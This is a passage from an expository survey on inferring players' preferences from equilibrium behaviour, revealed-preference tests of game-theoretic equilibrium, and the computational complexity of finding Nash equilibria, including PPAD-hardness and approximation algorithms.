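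log(1/*δ*) / log(1/(1 − *π*ₘᵢₙ)) + (*n* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*².

The first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use, and the second is the number needed to measure how often they use them. With ten actions per player, *π*ₘᵢₙ = 1%, *δ* = 5% and *ε* = 0.01, and leaving out constants, the terms come to about 300 and 130,000, so nearly all the observations go into measuring the frequencies.

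The other way is to assume only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than *α* by deviating. A worker who always works may then prefer shirking by up to *α*. A worker who shirks with probability *π* may prefer working by up to *α*/*π*, because occasional shirking lowers average utility only slightly. Utilities between −1 and 1 never differ by more than 2, so this limit has no effect once *π* is below *α*/2. Very rare shirking therefore no longer implies indifference, and the two sets of possible utilities converge as *π* shrinks.

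The number of observations needed is now of order

(*n* + log(1/*δ*)) / (*ε*²*α*),

so a tolerance of 0.01 makes the problem about a hundred times harder than a tolerance close to 1. The hardest cases are those in which *π* is near *α*/2. The limit *α*/*π* then starts to bind, and its position depends on the exact value of *π*, which is hard to measure because the action is rare.

A simple procedure achieves both rates, up to logarithmic factors in the exact case and for small *ε* in the approximate case. The observer counts how often each player used each action and keeps every table of utilities for which those frequencies are an exact or approximate equilibrium. A list of linear inequalities defines this set. An observer who believes that the players are in exact equilibrium can still allow a positive *α*, since the larger set also contains the true utilities, but it gives less information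 about them.

These rates describe how quickly an observer can learn the feasible set, not how large it is. Even if the observer estimates one player's feasible set perfectly in a fully mixed 10 × 10 game, the set still has 81 dimensions after removing those due to strategic equivalence.

### When the ambiguity matters

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), ambiguity about a single decision-maker's goals is generally not a problem if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended application. Gao similarly proves that, in economic models, data can determine a quantity only if it has the same value for all equivalent utilities. Choice probabilities meet this condition, but welfare levels generally do not.

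Predicting more of the same behaviour in the same game passes the test, because every member of the feasible set makes the observed play an equilibrium. The prediction assumes that the players stay in that equilibrium. The two friends might both start going to the same café, which is also an equilibrium of their game. Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, so no such switch is possible there.

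The utilities matter once the game changes. Suppose again that the observer knows nothing about the wage scheme, and that a third party now gives the worker a bonus worth 1 unit of utility for working. The table shows three workers who all fit the old record, in which inspections took place on 40% of days. Each difference is the utility of working minus the utility of shirking, before the bonus.

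| Difference if inspected | Difference if not inspected | Inspections in the new mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4 | 30% |
| 3 | −2 | 20% |
| −6 | 4 | 50% |

If inspections stayed at 40%, the forecast would be the same for all three, because each was indifferent before and would now always work. But the inspector would respond to that, and the observer has no basis for predicting where the two will settle. From the old record, the observer can learn only that the worker's two differences average to zero with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. When the inspector's behaviour changes, the weights change too, and the observer needs to know the value of each difference.

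*On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2017) finds the same pattern in a more realistic model. Two firms decide in each period whether to be active in a market. Each firm's utility depends on a random element that only that firm knows and on both firms' decisions in the current and previous periods, which can combine in sixteen ways. If the firms behave symmetrically, their equilibrium provides only four probabilities.

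In the true model, a firm alone in the market earns 1.2, two active firms lose 1.2 each, entry costs 0.2 and leaving brings in 0.1. In the alternative model, a firm earns zero unless both firms are active. With suitable values for the remaining four payoffs, the alternative produces exactly the same behaviour. The cost of entry then rises by 0.25 in both models. The table gives the probability that a firm is active.

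| Active in the previous period | Before the change | Rival's behaviour held fixed, both models | New equilibrium, true model | New equilibrium, alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.576 | 0.527 | 0.634 | 0.516 |
| Only the rival | 0.305 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 0.243 |
| Only this firm | 0.842 | 0.875 | 0.983 | 0.836 |
| Both firms | 0.595 | 0.643 | 0.692 | 0.612 |

The two models' predictions match to three decimal places when the rival's behaviour is held fixed. But once the rival adjusts, a higher entry cost makes firms more likely to enter an empty market in the true model and less likely in the alternative.

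Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture that, without extra restrictions on payoffs, the same is true of all practically relevant predictions in dynamic games of this kind. Knowing the structure can make a prediction possible, as it did when the wage doubled in the inspection game, because the equilibrium there depended only on ratios already known from the old record.

Sometimes an analyst can predict the effect of a policy without recovering payoffs. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) gives conditions for this in games with a single equilibrium. The policy can change only a publicly observed part of the payoffs, such as a tax, and must keep it within its past range. The analyst can then rely on how players behaved when that part took similar values. A record from one unchanging game contains no variation in that part of the payoffs.

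If neither route is available, the analyst can still report the range of answers that the feasible utilities allow. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) do this for models of choice over time in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They note that the data determine only a narrow set of predictions exactly in these models. They derive bounds on quantities such as average welfare, then add mild assumptions that gradually narrow the bounds. A reader can then see how much of the conclusion comes from the data and how much from each assumption.

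## Testing equilibrium when preferences are unknown

The inferences so far assume that the players are in equilibrium. Behaviour in a single game can hardly refute that assumption when the observer doesn't know the players' preferences. If two players always end up in the same cell of the table, the observer can suppose that each prefers that cell to any they could switch to on their own, which makes it an equilibrium. If the players randomise, some non-trivial utilities fit whatever probabilities they use. Only correlation between their actions would count against Nash equilibrium, which requires them to randomise independently. To test the rest of the theory, the observer has to watch the same players in several related games.

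### Taking actions away

Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, imagined observing the same players choose from different sets of available actions. With two players, any selection of rows and columns from the full table forms a smaller table, and the observer sees which cells, or joint actions, the players choose from each one. Their preferences over the cells are fixed but unknown. The behaviour is Nash-rationalisable if some pair of preferences makes the chosen cells of every table exactly that table's pure Nash equilibria. Only the players' rankings of the cells matter for this test.

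Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, restates Sprumont's two conditions:

- Persistence under contraction. A joint action chosen from a table is also chosen from any smaller table that still contains it. Moreover, if only one player has a choice and something chosen from the larger table is still available in the smaller one, then everything chosen from the smaller table was also chosen from the larger.
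- Persistence under expansion. A joint action chosen from two tables is also chosen from the smallest table that contains them both.

Taking away actions that an equilibrium doesn't use only removes opportunities to deviate, so it remains an equilibrium. When two tables are combined, every deviation from an outcome chosen in both was already available in one of them, and the player declined it there. The extra clause about a single player ensures that ties remain ties. Sprumont proved the harder converse, that any behaviour satisfying both conditions can be rationalised by some preferences.

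Suppose two people can each cooperate (C) or defect (D). If one of them has no choice, the other defects. If both are free to choose, they cooperate.

| Open to player 1 | Open to player 2 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| C or D | C | D, C |
| C or D | D | D, D |
| C | C or D | C, D |
| D | C or D | D, D |
| C or D | C or D | C, C |

This violates both conditions. Mutual cooperation is chosen from the full table and is still available when player 2 can only cooperate, but player 1 then defects. Mutual defection is chosen in both cases where one player can only defect, so it should also be chosen from the full table. No fixed ranking of the four outcomes makes this behaviour a Nash equilibrium. The players may still be reasonable. Perhaps each is generous only to someone who was free to defect. Their preferences would then depend on what the other person could have done, which Sprumont's framework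 doesn't allow.

People can also fail the test even if they always play an equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés, both prefer the first, and they always meet there when they can. If one is stuck at the second café, the other goes there too. Persistence under expansion then requires them to sometimes choose the second café even when both friends could go to either, because meeting there is also an equilibrium. Sprumont also studied a partial version of the test, in which the chosen actions only have to be among the equilibria.

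The worker and the inspector fail the test for a different reason. The test assumes that every table has a pure equilibrium, but theirs has none. In every cell, one of them would rather switch, and does so once the other is held to a single action. Persistence under contraction therefore rules out every cell as a choice from the full table. Lee notes that allowing mixed strategies would cause other difficulties, because the observed actions would no longer directly reveal preferences.

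The test also needs a great deal of data. The number of sub-tables in which at least one player has a choice, counting the full table, rises from five for a two-by-two table to more than a million for a ten-by-ten table.

### Rivals or partners

Lee proved that the same data fit a zero-sum game, in which two players' interests are directly opposed, exactly when they satisfy Sprumont's two conditions and a third, interchangeability. Interchangeability means that if the players choose both (*a*, *b*) and (*a*′, *b*′) from a table, they must also choose (*a*, *b*′) and (*a*′, *b*).

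Suppose now that the friends like cafés A and B equally, so that they choose both AA and BB but never AB or BA, where the first letter is the first friend's café. Could their interests be opposed? When the second friend is stuck at A, the first goes there, so the first likes AA at least as much as BA. When the first is stuck at B, the second goes there, so the second likes BB at least as much as BA. With opposed interests, the first must then like BA at least as much as BB. The other two restricted games complete the chain for the first friend:

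AA ≥ BA ≥ BB ≥ AB ≥ AA.

If the friends' interests were opposed, all four outcomes would have to be equally good, and the friends would choose all four. They don't, so their interests are not opposed. We could not tell friends looking for each other from players of rock-paper-scissors by observing a single mixed equilibrium, but we can tell that the friends want to meet by restricting their actions and observing what they choose.

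Lee suggests using the condition in experiments where subjects may care more about beating their opponent than about the money. A game with symmetric money payoffs becomes zero-sum when each player cares only about the difference in earnings.

But interchangeability has no effect when the players choose only one cell from each table. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma defect whenever they can. This fits the usual payoffs. It also fits players who care only about the difference between those payoffs, which is 0 when they act alike and 5 or −5 when they don't. And it fits the altered dilemma of the last section, in which mutual defection is best for both. More generally, Sprumont proved that with two players and one chosen cell per table, any behaviour that fits Nash equilibrium also fits perfect cooperation, in the sense that some preferences make each chosen cell the only Pareto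 optimal one in its table. The converse is false. Passing the equilibrium test therefore doesn't show that the players are acting independently, let alone that they are rivals.

### Outcomes without the game tree

Many games are played in turns. If every player sees all the earlier moves, we can predict the result by backward induction. We work out what the last player would do, then what the previous player would do in anticipation, and so on back to the start. This gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is optimal from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

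Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, consider an observer who sees only which final outcome emerges from each set of possible outcomes. They prove that backward induction can explain any pattern at all. For example, suppose a group chooses A over B, A over C and B over C, but picks C when all three are available. The outcome that loses every pairwise choice wins the three-way one. Five players are enough to produce this:

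| Player | Decision | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand over to player 2 or player 3 | A, C, B |
| 2 | A or B | B, A |
| 3 | Hand over to player 4 or player 5 | B, C, A |
| 4 | A or C | C, A |
| 5 | A or B | A, B |

When all the outcomes are available, player 2 would pick B, player 4 would pick C and player 5 would pick A. Player 3 would therefore hand over to player 4. Player 1 then has a choice between B and C, and chooses C. If C is unavailable, player 4 can only pick A, so every choice by player 3 leads to A. Player 2 would still pick B, but player 1 prefers A, so the result is A. The other two pairs also give the observed outcomes.

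When the group's choices follow a ranking except on several sets of outcomes, the general proof explains the exceptions by adding players. Bossert and Sprumont take two of the exceptional sets and build two trees. Each tree follows the ranking on a different one of these sets and reproduces the group's actual choices everywhere else. A new player moves first and chooses which tree to enter. On either of the two sets, one tree yields the ranking's favourite and the other yields the group's actual choice, which the new player prefers. Repeating this step reduces every pattern of choices to patterns with at most one exception, which Bossert and Sprumont handle directly. *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) extends the theorem to choices with ties, and *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) extends it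 to random choices.

The theory can fit any choices here because the observer doesn't know the tree, including how many players there are and who moves when. Bossert and Sprumont report that the theory becomes refutable again under a restriction studied by Xu and Zhou, in which each outcome can appear only once in the tree. The example above violates this restriction because A appears three times.

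Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, instead assume that the observer knows the tree and who moves at each point, and sees the result each time some of the final outcomes are removed. Subgame-perfect play then has three testable consequences, which together are also sufficient:

- No player's revealed preferences form a cycle.
- If play passes through some point on the way to an outcome, a game starting at that point has the same outcome.
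- At each point, the player who moves prefers the result that follows to the result of any other move, given how play would continue after it.

Knowing the game tree makes the test of backward induction stricter. Suppose a firm can stay out of a market or enter it, and if it enters, the existing firm can share the market or start a price war. A pattern of choice specifies which outcome is chosen from each pair of outcomes and from all three, so there are 24 possible patterns. If the tree is unknown, all 24 fit backward induction. If it is known, the choices from pairs determine the choice from all three, and only 8 patterns fit.

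One pattern that fails the test for subgame-perfect equilibrium has the entrant staying out when everything is possible, even though the existing firm would share the market after entry and the entrant would enter if a price war were impossible. *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games* (Ray and Snyder, 2003) shows that this behaviour may still be a Nash equilibrium. If the entrant would rather stay out than face a price war, the threat of one could keep it out, even if the existing firm wouldn't carry it out. Allowing for such empty threats raises the number of patterns that fit from 8 to 10. Neither theory fits an entrant that stays out when everything is possible but enters whenever the existing firm has only one possible response.

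### Known rankings, unknown strength of preference

Even an observer who knows the game and every player's ranking of outcomes may be unable to refute equilibrium. In a Bayesian game, players have private information, such as what an item at auction is worth to them, and assign probabilities to what the others know. In a Bayes equilibrium, each player maximises expected utility given these probabilities and the others' strategies. Ledyard (1986), in *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, proved that almost any behaviour is consistent with Bayes equilibrium. If every combination of private information has positive probability and no player's strategy is dominated, meaning that no alternative is always at least as good and sometimes better, then one can change each player's utilities, without changing their ranking of outcomes, so that the strategies form an equilibrium.

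The inspection game illustrates the rescaling for one player, the worker. Working gives a utility of 6, while shirking gives 0 if there is an inspection and 10 if there isn't. A worker who expects an inspection with probability 90% and shirks gets only 1 on average, which looks like a mistake. But if undetected shirking is worth 100 instead of 10, the ranking of outcomes is the same and shirking gives 10 on average, which is better than working.

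The observer does not know how strongly the players prefer one outcome to another, which determines the risks they will take. The observer could learn this from the players' choices between gambles with known odds, but otherwise has to make assumptions. According to *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, the theory does have implications, but they come from assumptions about utilities, probabilities and equilibrium taken together. Quantal response equilibrium has a similar problem unless the observer restricts the players' errors.

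Auctions show what such assumptions can achieve. Suppose a bidder who values an item at *v* and bids *b* wins with probability *P*(*b*) and expects to pay *T*(*b*). If utility is linear in money, the expected gain is *vP*(*b*) − *T*(*b*), and the best bid satisfies

*v* = *T*′(*b*)/*P*′(*b*).

If bidders with higher values bid more, the ratio on the right must rise with the bid. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) bases tests on a ratio of this kind, including tests for cases where all the players know something about the game that the observer doesn't. Linear utility rules out the rescaling that Ledyard's theorem relies on.

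### Gaps in the record

Sprumont's test requires choices from every possible table, and real records usually contain far fewer. Carvajal (2004), in *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains*, studied players who choose numbers, such as prices or quantities, within limits that change from one observation to the next. The observer has a finite record, which may not include every equilibrium. Carvajal assumes that each player always has a single best reply, because otherwise indifference could explain any record. Nash equilibrium can then be refuted in principle, but the test has no power, so the observer should expect any record to pass. Two of a player's choices can conflict only if the other players made exactly the same choices both times, which hardly ever happens when they choose from a continuous range.

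Carvajal suggests adding assumptions where theory supports them, for example, that each player wants to do more when the others do more. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives an exact test for players with budgets, assuming that a single concave function captures everyone's incentives.

Gaps also make the test harder to carry out. Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, gives an example in which player 1 chooses between U and D, and player 2 among L, M and R:

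| Open to player 1 | Open to player 2 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| U or D | L or M | D, L |
| U or D | M or R | U, R |
| U | L or M | U, M |
| D | M or R | D, M |

No choice here directly contradicts another, but no preferences are consistent with all of them. The record doesn't show whether player 1 prefers (U, M) or (D, M). If player 1 likes (U, M) at least as much as (D, M), then (U, M) is an equilibrium of the first table, because the third row shows that player 2 prefers it to (U, L). But the players did not choose it. If player 1 prefers (D, M), then (D, M) is an equilibrium of the second table, because player 2 prefers it to (D, R). The players did not choose that either.

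The observer could have found the problem more easily by also watching player 1 choose between U and D with player 2 restricted to M. Galambos proves that such observations are enough in general. For every table, the record must also include each case in which one player keeps the same options and the others are each restricted to a single action. A ten-by-ten table requires only twenty of these extra cases. The test then closely resembles GARP. It requires the players to choose a joint action whenever chains of choices show that every player likes it at least as much as anything they could switch to. A computer can check this in polynomial time.

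Galambos proves that without the extra observations, the problem is NP-complete even with two players. The difficulty comes from the joint actions that the players did not choose. A chosen joint action shows that each player likes it at least as much as every alternative open to them. An unchosen one shows only that some player would have wanted to deviate from it, without showing who or to what. In a three-by-three table with one chosen cell, each of the other eight has four possible explanations.

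Like Kuleshov and Schrijvers, Galambos starts the proof from 3-SAT. Each clause becomes a table with an unchosen cell that some player must want to leave, with one possible deviation for each of the clause's three parts. Other tables prevent a variable from counting as both true and false. Finding preferences that fit therefore amounts to satisfying all the clauses. Galambos also shows that, unless P = NP, no condition like GARP, which restricts chains of revealed preferences, can characterise Nash equilibrium for incomplete records.

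This doesn't contradict the finding that a linear program can easily rationalise a single mixed equilibrium. That program uses the frequencies of play in one game to find numerical utilities, and it requires only that the observed play be an equilibrium, so other equilibria may exist. Its conditions are linear and must all hold, so the utilities that satisfy them form a convex set, which linear programming can search efficiently. Galambos's observer has pure choices from many overlapping tables, which reveal only rankings, and must also ensure that no unchosen cell is an equilibrium.

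That last requirement makes the set of allowed utilities non-convex. Suppose that under one set of utilities, player 1 would gain 1 by leaving an unchosen cell and player 2 would lose 3, while under another, player 1 would lose 3 and player 2 would gain 1. The cell is not an equilibrium in either case. But if we average the two sets of utilities, each player would lose 1 by leaving, so the cell is an equilibrium.

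If the chosen actions only have to be among the equilibria, and players are never indifferent, the observer can check each player separately for cycles. Pure choices and rankings therefore do not make the problem hard on their own. *General revealed preference theory* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2017) uses this weaker requirement and proves that it gives a workable test based only on observed choices. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) likewise tests each player separately, in polynomial time, for a theory in which players need only choose one of their few best actions. Under the weaker requirement, the friends who always meet at the better café now pass, but so would friends who always met at the worse one.

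## Why computing a Nash equilibrium is hard

Galambos showed that deciding whether any preferences fit an observer's incomplete record can be NP-complete. Finding an equilibrium when the utilities are known is hard in a different way. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, so the difficulty is in finding one rather than in deciding whether one exists.

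### A question whose answer is always yes

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of any yes answer. For 3-SAT, the proof is an assignment that satisfies all the clauses. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that finding an equilibrium cannot be NP-complete, because the matching yes-or-no question is whether the game has an equilibrium, and the answer is always yes.

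The same difficulty arises when the task is to find an equilibrium. Suppose someone could translate every 3-SAT formula into a two-player game, so that any equilibrium of the game showed whether the formula was satisfiable. For an unsatisfiable formula, the equilibrium would then be a short proof that no assignment satisfies it. Most computer scientists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has such a proof.

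NP-hardness applies again when we ask for an equilibrium with a chosen property, because there may be none. For example, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives a player at least a certain payoff. According to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023), it is also NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium uses a particular action.

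Some extra requirements on an equilibrium do not make it harder to find. An equilibrium is quasi-strict if each player uses every action that is a best reply. Every two-player game has such an equilibrium, and *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) proves that finding one is no harder, up to a polynomial factor, than finding any equilibrium.

### The end of the line

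In the 1990s Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, short for "Polynomial Parity Argument, Directed", largely to describe problems like computing a Nash equilibrium. The standard example, End-of-the-Line, concerns a network whose nodes have *n*-bit labels. The input is a pair of circuits rather than an explicit list of nodes and arrows. One circuit computes a successor for any label, and the other computes a predecessor. An arrow runs from *x* to *y* if *y* is the successor of *x* and *x* is the predecessor of *y*.

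Each node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate paths and cycles, along with any isolated nodes. The node 00…0 has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends. With three bits, the network might look like this:

```
000 → 101 → 011 → 110
010 → 111
001 → 100 → 001 (a cycle)
```

Here 110, 010 and 111 are all correct answers. At least one correct answer always exists, because the path with 00…0 at one end has another end.

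An obvious method is to start at 00…0 and follow the arrows. This is quick with eight nodes, but each added bit doubles the number of nodes while making the circuits only slightly larger. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ nodes, and a computer that checks a billion nodes a second would need tens of trillions of years to follow a path through most of them. A method that analyses the circuits could avoid following the path, but nobody has found one that works in general.

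A problem is in PPAD if one can quickly translate it into End-of-the-Line so that any solution to the translated problem gives a solution to the original. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every problem in PPAD translates into it in the same way. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of PPAD. No one has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, and one exists if P = NP.

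### Following a path to an equilibrium

For two players, the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds an exact equilibrium by following a path of this kind. Call an action settled if its player doesn't use it or if it is a best reply to the other player's strategy. In an equilibrium, every action is settled. The algorithm allows one chosen action to be unsettled and adjusts the strategies until that action is settled too.

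In the worker and inspector game, let the chosen action be working. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. The worker always works. The inspector's best reply is never to inspect.
2. Shirking is now the worker's best reply, so the algorithm raises the probability of shirking. It stops at 20%, where inspecting becomes as good for the inspector as not inspecting.
3. The algorithm raises the probability of inspection. It stops at 40%, where working becomes as good for the worker as shirking.

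Every action is now settled, and this is the equilibrium found earlier. In a game without ties, each intermediate position has exactly one next position and one previous position, so the positions form paths. One path starts from an artificial position in which nobody plays anything, and all the other ends are equilibria. With a rule for telling forwards from backwards, this is an instance of End-of-the-Line. Rubinstein (2016) notes in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that this structure puts the problem in PPAD, even though the algorithm can take exponential time.

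With more players, a similar argument starts from Nash's existence proof. Nash defined a function that takes everyone's mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would do better. The equilibria are exactly the points that this function leaves unchanged, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is at least one.

Suppose for simplicity that the possible strategies form a triangle. To find a fixed point approximately, we cut the triangle into tiny triangles and colour each corner red, blue or green according to the direction in which the function moves it. If a tiny triangle has all three colours, the function moves its corners in conflicting directions. Since the corners are close together and the function is continuous, it must move them very little, so they are close to a fixed point.

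We can treat every edge with a red end and a blue end as a door. A three-coloured triangle has one door, and any other triangle has two or none. We can arrange the colours so that the outer boundary has only one door. Someone who enters there and never goes back through the same door can stop only in a three-coloured triangle. This argument proves Sperner's lemma, and it turns the search into End-of-the-Line, with the tiny triangles as nodes. But making the error exponentially small requires exponentially many triangles.

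### Games that do arithmetic

The harder direction is to show that a fast method for finding equilibria would solve every problem in PPAD. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou did this for four players in 2006. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, describe their reduction, which first turns the problem into a search for a fixed point in three dimensions and then into a game. In outline:

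1. Embed the paths of an End-of-the-Line network in a cube and define a function on the cube that has approximate fixed points only near the ends of paths.
2. Build a circuit that computes this function, and connect its outputs to its inputs. The values in the circuit are consistent only at a fixed point.
3. Replace the circuit with a large game in which each value is the probability that some player chooses action 1 rather than 0.
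4. Replace the large game with one that has only a few players.

The third step needs small groups of players, called gadgets, that perform arithmetic whenever they are in equilibrium. For example, suppose two players choose action 1 with probabilities *a* and *b*, and we want an output player to choose it with probability *c* = *a* + *b*. We add a helper who earns *a* + *b* on average by choosing "sum" and *c* on average by choosing "output". The output player earns 1 if it chooses action 1 when the helper chooses "sum", or action 0 when the helper chooses "output", and 0 otherwise.

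Let *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4. If *c* were 0.9, the helper would choose "output", so the output player would always choose action 0, making *c* 0 instead of 0.9. If *c* were 0.5, the helper would choose "sum", and *c* would be 1 instead of 0.5. Only *c* = 0.7 is stable. At any other value, as with the worker and the inspector, one player's best response gives the other a reason to switch. If *a* + *b* is more than 1, *c* is 1. The helper and the output player don't affect the input players' payoffs, so the gadget doesn't disturb its inputs.

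*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) lists the other gates in such circuits, which produce constants, multiply by a constant, copy, subtract and compare. The comparison gate is unreliable when the two values are equal. A player who earns *b* from action 1 and *a* from action 0 will choose action 1 if *a* is smaller and action 0 if *a* is larger, but may choose either action or mix them if the two are equal. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou dealt with this by repeating the calculation at many nearby points and averaging the results, so that a few unreliable comparisons have little effect.

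In the fourth step, each of the few remaining players represents many players in the large game, and chooses one of them and an action for that player. A side game lowers the payoff of any representative who neglects someone they represent, which keeps the choices evenly spread.

Two groups soon proved that the problem is just as hard with three players. In 2006, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two. Many researchers had expected two-player games to be easier, because they always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities if the utilities are rational, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds one exactly. With Shang-Hua Teng, Chen and Deng extended the result to approximate equilibria whose permitted error shrinks only polynomially as the number of actions grows. They also showed, under a standard assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm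 works even if the utilities are changed slightly at random, so the hardness doesn't depend on a few finely tuned games.

With three or more players, an exact equilibrium can be hard even to write down. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) cites three-player games with whole-number payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, and four-player games where the probabilities cannot be written even with roots of whole numbers. The PPAD results for these games therefore concern approximations with a tiny error. Finding the exact probabilities is complete for the class FIXP, which contains the corresponding exact fixed-point problems.

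### What linear programming can solve

The worker and inspector game has only two actions per player, but it also belongs to a class that is easy at any size. It is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game in which the worker receives the following amounts and the inspector loses them:

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 6 | 4 |
| Shirk | 0 | 8 |

Working gives a payoff 6 higher than shirking if there is an inspection and 4 lower if there isn't, just as in the original game. The inspector's payoff differences are also the same, so the two games have the same equilibrium.

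In a zero-sum game, whatever is best for the inspector is worst for the worker. A worker who works with probability *p* can thus count on the smaller of 6*p* and 4*p* + 8(1 − *p*), and the best choice of *p* solves a linear program:

maximise *v* subject to *v* ≤ 6*p*, *v* ≤ 8 − 4*p* and 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1.

The solution is *p* = 0.8 with *v* = 4.8. The inspector solves a similar program to make the worker's payoff as small as possible. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programs have the same value, so neither player can improve on the result. More actions add unknowns and inequalities, but a computer can still solve the programs in polynomial time. If the players' interests aren't opposed, the inspector's best reply may not be the worst one for the worker, so the method fails.

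Opposed interests alone do not make an equilibrium easy to compute. In the program above, the payoff is also linear in each player's probabilities. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) studies problems in which one side minimises and the other maximises a more general polynomial. For polynomials of degree 3, it is PPAD-hard to find even a stationary point, where neither side can gain at first order by a small change.

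Correlated equilibria are easy to compute whether or not the players' interests conflict, because their conditions are linear in the joint distribution *P* once the utilities are known. The linear program has one unknown for each cell of the table, and it always has a solution because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Gilboa and Zemel's questions also become easy to answer. For example, maximising the total payoff under the same conditions gives the correlated equilibrium with the highest total.

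This assumes the whole table is available. In a game played in turns, a player's strategy is a plan for every situation that might arise, so ten separate yes-or-no decisions already give 1,024 plans. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) considers the problem of computing correlated equilibria over such plans when the input is the game tree. The paper shows that this problem is in PPAD and reduces the search for an approximate two-player Nash equilibrium to an exact version of this problem.

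### How close a fast algorithm can get

In an *ε*-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than *ε* by deviating. We assume that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, which gives *ε* a fixed scale.

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found an algorithm for any fixed *ε*. Take an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with *n* actions each. Draw *k* actions at random from each player's strategy, and replace the strategy with an even mixture of the draws. If *k* is a large enough multiple of (log *n*)/*ε*², there is a positive chance that no action's expected payoff changes by more than a small fraction of *ε*. Some even mixture of *k* draws per player must therefore be an *ε*-approximate equilibrium. The algorithm doesn't know the exact equilibrium, so it tries every such mixture, which takes time

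*n*^*O*((log *n*)/*ε*²).

For fixed *ε* this is quasi-polynomial, between polynomial and exponential. With 1,000 actions, *n*³ is a billion, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is about 10³⁰ and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

Rubinstein proved that for some constant *ε* no algorithm can do much better, assuming the "exponential time hypothesis for PPAD", the conjecture that solving End-of-the-Line takes time roughly exponential in the size of the circuits. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) contains the main idea. The construction starts with a network game that has *m* players on each of two sides. Each player has two actions and three neighbours on the other side, and we assume that an approximate equilibrium takes about 2^*m* steps to find. A single player then stands in for each side, choosing a block of √*m* members and an action for each member.

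On average, about three links connect two such blocks, which is enough for the players' payoffs to reflect the original game. Each player now has roughly *n* = 2^√*m* actions. Since √*m* is about log₂ *n*, the 2^*m* steps become *n*^(log₂ *n*).

Babichenko and colleagues needed a further conjecture, called PCP for PPAD, which states that the circuit problem remains hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may give wrong values. Rubinstein's theorem does not need it. OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in September 2026, but *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes the announcement and still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis.

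OpenAI's proof would also strengthen a result that Golowich generated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and presented in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026). Golowich lets the error *ε* shrink as the game grows. Earlier lower bounds had an exponent of about (log *n*)/*ε*, which at *ε* = 0.01 is a hundred times smaller than the 2003 algorithm's. By using large blocks for one player and small ones for the other, Golowich raised the exponent to nearly (log *n*)/*ε*², as long as *ε* shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*. The 2003 algorithm is therefore close to the best possible over this range. The theorem assumes both PCP for PPAD and the time hypothesis, but would need only the time hypothesis if OpenAI's proof holds.

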